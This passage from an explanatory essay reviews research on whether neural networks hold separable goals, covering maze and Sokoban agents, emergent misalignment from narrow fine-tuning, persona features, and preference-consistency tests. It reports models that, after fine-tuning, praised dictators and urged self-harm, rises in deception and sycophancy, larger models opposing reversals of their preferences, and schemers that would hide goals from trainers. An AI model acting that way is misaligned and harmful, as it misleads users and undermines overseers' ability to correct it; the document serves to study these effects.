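The network was less likely to go for the cheese when each distance was larger. The effect of the last one, straight-line distance, is surprising because the network can't walk through walls, so an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as seeing an Oreo makes people want one. But they are cautious about this feature, and leaving it out lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%.

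They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values that acts as a rough map of the maze. Eleven of these channels track the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

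The researchers next chose a location and set one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network, in a single channel, to a high number. The network often ignored the real cheese and went roughly to the chosen location. They then removed the real cheese and calculated the average probability (geometric mean) of each correct step along the shortest path to the target. Across all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

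An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The edits worked best for squares near the network's usual route to the top right corner and became less reliable further away. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers didn't find.

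Both sides can cite this result as evidence. Someone who expects goal slots can point out that changing one number made the network use its existing navigation skills to reach a place where it had never earned a reward. A defender of shard theory can answer that the network had at least two goals, that the situation influenced which one it pursued, and that no edit in a single place could fully redirect it. Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", which partly supports both views.

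However, the edit may not have changed the goal. The eleven channels record where the cheese is, which makes them part of the network's world model. Editing them is more like giving the chess program a false picture of the board than swapping the signs in its scoring line. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it didn't increase the network's cheese-seeking.

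The researchers came closer to editing a motive with a similar vector for the top right corner. Adding it made the network more likely to go there, and they suspect that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. If the vector could both raise and lower that priority, one would expect subtracting it to make the network less likely to go there, but it didn't. None of the edits gave the network a new kind of goal, such as looking for dead ends.

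### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better place to look for a planner because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free training. The network had a memory and ran its computation three times before each move, but nobody had given it a search procedure or a model of the game.

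The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network often abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. The agent's plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

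The researchers then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added values to the network's activations to make the agent plan the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits using probes with random weights.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
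| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the agent's plan but not its objective, since it still put every box on a target. In this sense, the plan is separate from the objective. This is good evidence for a planner, which Pope and Turner also expect, but it isn't evidence for a goal slot, because Bush and colleagues didn't try to give the agent a different objective.

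Two studies from the research organisation FAR.AI examined a similar network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plans predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead, and that it sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning method from the network's weights.

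The network has 96 channels, and 59 of them store planned paths. For instance, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Certain weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so the network can try another. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced its success by 10.5%.

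Whether the objective is separate from this machinery depends on what one counts as the objective. The targets' locations have their own channels, so in principle one could edit where the network represents a target, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. But the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the weights that start new paths at boxes and targets, rather than stored in a channel. The values in the path channels also represent the plan and serve as a rough estimate of how good it is.

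The network's preference for short routes is even harder to separate from its planning. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first and suppresses the alternatives. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the path channels that the network stores estimates of path length and compares them. To test whether this speed limit explains the preference, they started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and one seven. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer one needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

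In ordinary levels this network behaves as if it valued short routes, but researchers couldn't remove that preference by editing a goal. They would have to change how the search works. The network's skill was easier to change separately. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards and failed on some much larger ones because its plans faded before they were complete. Making the weights that maintain and extend plans 20% stronger let it solve one 40 × 40 level without giving it a new aim.

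Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger and colleagues predicted these learned searchers in 2019. The evidence that the network learned to search is strong, and Taufeeque's team found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks trained from different starting points. A mesa-optimizer must also represent its objective explicitly, and it is less clear that this network does. The team points to the values in the path channels as evidence of an objective, but those values are mixed up with the plan.

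### Attempts to swap goals in 2026

More recent experiments have tried to transfer a goal from one run of a system to another. *ManipScope* (2026) tests models that control robot arms. Researchers took a model's internal representation of the future from a run with one instruction and inserted it into a run with a different instruction. The arm's movements changed. Because a change in behaviour needn't be a change of goal, the researchers measured whether the commanded movements brought the arm closer to one target than to the other. The results didn't establish that the model had usefully adopted the other run's goal.

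*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a clearer failure with gpt-oss-20b, an open language model acting as an agent moving around a grid. The researchers replaced activations in one layer with activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. None of 456 replacements changed the model's next move. This could mean that the model has no goal slot, but it could also mean that other layers or positions in the text still carried the original information. The researchers also made 144 replacements that shouldn't have changed the move, and none did. That control doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because an edit that never has any effect would pass it.

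Goal transfer has worked better for programming subtasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) moved a model's encoding of its next subtask into a program in another language, where the model usually carried out at least part of that subtask.

Further training is another way to replace a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small maze agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then trained copies of them to reach a different one. They then tested each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents still favoured features of the first object they had been trained to reach, whereas they should have cared only about the second if the new training had simply overwritten the contents of a goal slot. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents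 came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the second object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training sometimes changed the final preferences considerably.

This is evidence against low path dependence, which Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes. It is weaker evidence on whether the agents had a goal slot. In the runs that produced these findings, the second round of training never offered the first object as an alternative, so keeping the old preference did not reduce the agents' reward. A slot that held a separate value for each colour and shape could have produced the same result.

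The agents' choices were also fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and predicted choices with this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. No set of scores could fit a cycle like the one with the pizza toppings. The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although training had done nothing to make these choices consistent. This gives some support to people who expect coherence, but agents choosing between coloured shapes have few opportunities to contradict themselves.

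### How far small agents can speak for larger systems

The maze network is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters, but its training may be the more important difference. On Wentworth's account, a planner develops a changeable target because it has to solve many different problems, and this network only had to find cheese. The fact that it couldn't be fully redirected is therefore weak evidence about systems that train on thousands of tasks and take their goals from a prompt.

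The Sokoban networks' memory has the same layout as the board, so they can store a plan as a map that researchers can read. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A language model planning a holiday has no such map, and its plans may take a form that these methods would miss.

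None of these game-playing agents knew it was in training, so none could have behaved well to protect some other goal. They therefore provide no direct evidence about how often training produces schemers.

Positive findings carry over better, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. The Sokoban networks show that model-free training can produce a real planner, which counts against the view that such networks contain only habits. They also show that a planner can have preferences that aren't stored as a goal. If a larger system had a similar bias built into its search, the bias would remain even after researchers gave the system a good target, which would be a problem for Wentworth's proposal to make AI systems safe by retargeting their search.

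## What language models show about cheap dispositions and consistent choices

The simplicity argument and shard theory lead to different expectations about how widely a language model will apply what it learns in further training. If training favours short descriptions, it should tend to produce changes that apply everywhere rather than changes with conditions attached, because conditions take extra bits to describe. If training builds context-dependent values, as Pope and Turner argue, a habit learned in one kind of situation should mostly stay there. Researchers can test this by teaching a model one narrow bad habit and then asking it about something else.

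### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect, called emergent misalignment, by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by giving it a second, much shorter round of training on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and told users to electrocute themselves.

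Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical code with requests explaining that it was for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the measured rate also depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

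Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and gives the model much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

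Shard theory can explain some spreading. In the juice example, one reward strengthened the weights on both the pouch and the blue wallpaper. If a model represents something like "the speaker is reckless" whenever it writes bad advice, training will also strengthen the influence of that representation, which may be active in many other conversations. To find out whether training favors the broader change, we have to compare it with a narrow one.

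### Forcing the change to stay narrow

A model can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming harmful only on medical questions or by becoming harmful in general. Both dispositions fit the training examples, just as heading for doors and heading for red things both fitted the imaginary maze game. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. (The Turner here is Edward, not the Alex Turner of shard theory.)

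Ordinary training on the bad advice produced the general disposition, so they had to force the narrow one. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

total loss = loss on medical examples + β × divergence from the original model on other subjects

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the example answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the original model would give a harmful answer to a question about money 1% of the time. The divergence would be about 0.006 bits if fine-tuning raised that to 2%, and about 1.7 bits if it raised it to 40%.

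With the penalty, training found a narrow solution, so the network can represent one. But the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical examples for a given size of weight change. It was also more stable, since disturbing the weights damaged it less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the general solution as much easier to reach by these measures. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a little more training without the penalty turned the narrow solution back into general misalignment.

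This is good evidence that training can favour a broad disposition over a narrow one that fits the same examples, but less direct evidence for the simplicity argument as a whole. Hubinger compares the full description lengths of different networks, while Soligo and colleagues measured how far two solutions were from one existing network. A solution can be close to GPT-4o or Qwen without being simple in itself, if the model already contains most of the parts.

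Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell, and looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. The differences between runs were small and shrank with more test questions. This weakly supports Hubinger's assumption of low path dependence, because every run started from the same model and learned from the same data.

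The strongest evidence on the other side concerns timing, since one might expect the broad disposition to appear first if it were the easiest thing to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. In the runs where models became broadly misaligned, they had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved normally on other questions.

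Developers can therefore often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early. This doesn't necessarily contradict Soligo and colleagues' finding that a narrow solution is harder to maintain. Training could begin with a partly narrow change, then move towards the general solution as it reduces the remaining loss. It could also begin changing the broad disposition well before the change shows up in the model's answers. Telling these possibilities apart requires looking inside the model.

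### Personas inside the network

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested them by steering. Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, without changing its weights.

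The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Such a character, for instance a "bad boy" persona, also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

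The feature can also change before behaviour does. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. This makes it more plausible that the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment had begun to change internally before their answers did, though Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data rather than the length of training.

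Nadaf looked for something similar in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions, a shared "persona subspace".

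Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and nearly all its answers were still coherent.

This looks rather like the edit to the chess program's scoring line, because a small change to the activations makes a model use the same language and much of the same knowledge to harm people instead of helping them. But the tests mostly scored single answers to short questions. A persona that gives harmful answers doesn't necessarily include an outcome that the model would plan and work towards for hours. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nadaf tested whether a steered model would carry out a long harmful plan as competently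 as it had carried out helpful ones.

Other results make the persona look less separable. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Nadaf measured both effects with the same alignment scores, so it is unclear whether the intervention removed a harmful disposition or the ability to represent a bad character. Removing the directions only after training, while the model answered questions, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. Permanent edits to the weights failed altogether, and after one of them, almost the same directions re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear.

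Timing is no clearer at this level. The first step of training on insecure code made misaligned answers slightly more likely than the first step on the same code with an educational explanation. But a first step on harmless chat had the same effect, somewhat more strongly. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8% of the time. The educational version was the control that made Betley and colleagues' result striking, but it didn't work as a control in this model.

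### How far the change spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment depends much more on context than talk of a single persona implies. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured the distance in its activations between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every more distant prompt got a less harmful answer.

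They also changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content. For example, a question about blood donation became a request for a small program that checks whether someone can give blood, with the same bad medical advice built into the code. Changing the format, in either direction, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. It is hard to see why format would matter so much if each dataset simply turned on the same general disposition.

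The directions inside the models also depended on the training data. In a model called Olmo, the misalignment directions produced by medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The directions produced by medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its answers got worse.

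A benchmark from November 2026 points the same way with newer models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They scored each change as a share of how much worse the behaviour could have become:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

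If a model's rate of deceptive answers rose from 50% to 75%, for instance, the shift would be 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The table shows results for five of the models. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination means making things up.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.730 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.406 |
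| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.271 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly changed in other ways, a pattern that a single general switch wouldn't produce. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the training method, which attaches small trainable additions to certain parts of a network and missed an important part of most of this model's layers. Part of Ministral's large shift may be lost ability rather than a change of disposition, because its scores on capability tests fell by nearly seven percentage points.

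Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions at exactly the same rate. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. They found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. However, the two studies covered different ranges of model size, and the largest model in the benchmark had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein began to see consistent effects.

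### A cheap switch or an inherited character

These results may mean that training switched the model from a good disposition to a bad one, both of which were available to it, because switching was easier than learning a rule about when to be bad. The ease of reversing the change seems to support this. Wang and colleagues took a model that was misaligned from training on insecure code and made it behave well again with just 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found in its own experiments that a similarly fast recovery was largely an effect of the length of the answers in the training data. Once the answers were of similar length, models again went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

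The other reading is that the model inherited the disposition from its original training on human writing. That writing contains many villains, cynics and reckless advisers, and a model that predicts it well has to represent how they talk. A character who knowingly gives bad medical advice will probably also give bad advice about money. Fine-tuning on the medical advice makes the model more likely to respond as that character, so it also shows the character's other traits.

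In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features in four open models to documents in a sample of a million web documents. The documents they found had recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. Safety training doesn't seem to be the source, because Wang and colleagues saw the same broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Nadaf's evidence is less decisive on this point because the persona directions came from a model already trained to follow instructions.

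The two readings are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that pointing to an existing reckless character takes 8 bits, limiting it to medical questions takes another 6, and specifying a new character takes 500. A strict simplicity prior would then favour the general disposition over the narrow one by 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 to one, and would favour both overwhelmingly over the new character. Switching to the reckless character takes few bits because the model inherited that character.

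This supports one part of the simplicity argument but weakens another. Training does seem to avoid extra conditions, at least when a general disposition is already available. But the dispositions it finds are closely connected to the data. The misaligned models behaved like stereotypical villains, and none of these experiments turned up anything like a desire for hydrogen. A defender of the argument could reply that the model also has a concept of hydrogen, so a goal that points to it would also add little complexity. But wanting hydrogen wouldn't lead the model to give bad medical advice unless it had worked out a plan in which the advice helps, and fine-tuning on examples of bad advice gives it no particular reason to form such a plan.

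These results don't quite refute low path dependence, even though earlier training determines which dispositions are easy to learn later. The assumption concerns only the order of training, and the documents about villains are part of the total training data whatever the order. To test it, someone would have to train models on the same material in a different order, as Brown and Young did with their small maze agents.

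The results are also mixed for shard theory. They depend on format and distance, as expected if training strengthens computations that were active in particular contexts. Domingues and colleagues also describe earlier work in which attempts to fix misaligned models only hid the problem, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when something in the prompt triggered them. But a disposition that spreads from car maintenance to bank robbery is much broader than a craving that depends on seeing an Oreo. Much of it also seems to come from predicting text, whereas in Pope and Turner's examples, values come mainly from reward.

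None of the experiments provides much evidence about scheming, because the models learned bad behavior in training and then showed it openly. A deceptively aligned model would behave well in training and hide its goal.

### Measuring preferences with forced choices

People who expect coherence predict that more capable models will make more consistent choices, even if training produces a mixture of dispositions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this prediction on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed the models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and required them to answer with the letter of the one they would prefer.

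The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and counted how often the model chose each one. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for noisy answers, and predicted choices with this formula:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number into a probability, using the bell curve. Suppose every variance is 0.5, x's average utility is one point above y's, and y's is one point above z's. The model should then choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z about 98% of the time. If no set of utilities predicted the model's choices well, its preferences would be incoherent.

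Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles like the one with the pizza toppings. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility. They valued a gamble at nearly the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. They also valued some situations as means to others. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance for a long list, but the utilities still failed to predict many of these choices.

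One result from Mazeika and colleagues is relevant to nostalgebraist's worry about agents that protect a fixed goal. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The researchers say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

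Larger models' preferences also became more similar to one another, which the researchers attribute mainly to overlap in the models' training text. This fits the idea that models inherit a character better than the idea that each picks up an arbitrary goal. Some of the inherited preferences were undesirable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

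That contradiction points to a weakness in the method. The collector from the earlier example always picks a stamp over a coin in the stamp room and the coin over the stamp in the coin room. Anyone who averaged the answers from both rooms would conclude that the collector was indifferent, which is a coherent preference, even though the same collector loses $20 by walking back and forth.

Averaging over the order of the options can hide instability in the same way. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 65%, so the method records a preference for the parrot, even though the model's usual choice depends on the order. Mazeika and colleagues averaged because people's answers also depend on how a question is framed, and they report that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same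 comparison. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the values that leading models express in surveys and found that the results changed a great deal with the format of the questions. A single utility function may therefore describe a model's average choices much better than its choices in a particular conversation.

### Bias and variance in mistakes

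Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. When a model fails at a task, it may fail in the same way every time, as one would expect of an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. Or it may fail differently each time, in which case its mistakes don't serve any goal in particular. The researchers separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

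error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to some question is 10, and three models each answer it twice.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
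| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 and 16 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. On every kind of task, the mistakes became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

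Models may reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to a single question into halves with longer and shorter reasoning. The mistakes in the longer half were much less coherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. But long reasoning doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and, for every model except Sonnet 4, the mistakes became slightly more coherent.

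Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were equally coherent or somewhat less so, although this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer mistakes on both. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² fell from 50 to 10 and variance from 50 to 30, total error would fall from 100 to 40, but error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 75%.

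The same pattern appeared in a toy experiment on the question Hubinger and colleagues raised about learned optimizers. Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

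Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks give this only limited support, because most had a clear right answer that the models had also been trained to give, so a model with an unusual goal would have had little reason to get them wrong. They also worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will dominate as models improve.

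Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging the results of E separate attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so with 32 attempts only about 3% of the variance is left. An agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, but it can often check its work and correct mistakes. METR's measured time horizons suggest that newer models do this much better, because a model that left random mistakes uncorrected at every step couldn't finish such long tasks half the time. Some of the remaining mistakes may be random.

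### Consistency, randomness and the goal slot

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measured different things, although their results seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues studied which outcomes a model prefers, and Hägele and colleagues measured how reliably it reaches one. A chess player can always prefer winning to losing and still blunder differently in every game.

Consistent preferences don't prove that a model has a goal slot, because twelve shards with fixed weights would produce equally consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and the probes worked better on larger models. This shows that the activations contain the information, but to show that it sits in a goal slot, someone would have to change it and find that the model plans for different outcomes with the same skill. The researchers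 also changed some models' preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to unfamiliar questions. But they changed the preferences as a whole, which doesn't show whether the model stores them separately from everything else.

Forced choices would be a poor way to find a schemer's goal in any case. Like Pascal, who follows the Bible out of fear, a schemer would give the answers its trainers wanted as long as it thought they were watching. Its answers could be perfectly consistent without being evidence of its real goal.

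Random mistakes don't prove that a model is made of shards, either. Adding random noise to the basic chess program's scores would make it play different moves in the same position, but its goal would still be on one line of code. The collector has no fixed goal and yet behaves completely predictably within each room. What shards predict is that behaviour will differ between contexts, and one can separate this from randomness by splitting the variance:

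total variance = average variance within a context + variance between the averages of different contexts

Suppose we score choosing the stamp as 1 and choosing the coin as 0, and compare the collector with someone who decides by coin toss in both rooms.

| Chooser | Stamp room | Coin room | Variance within rooms | Variance between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector with shifting weights | always the stamp | always the coin | 0 | 0.25 |
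| Someone who tosses a coin | stamp half the time | stamp half the time | 0.25 | 0 |

The total variance is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them. In their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so the variance they measured includes both kinds. A better test for shards would be to ask a model the same question many times in each of several settings and measure how far its typical answer moves between settings. Even then, a different answer might come from the world model. A model that recommends a drug in one conversation and advises against it in another may have the same values in both, but have inferred from the wording that the second patient is a child.
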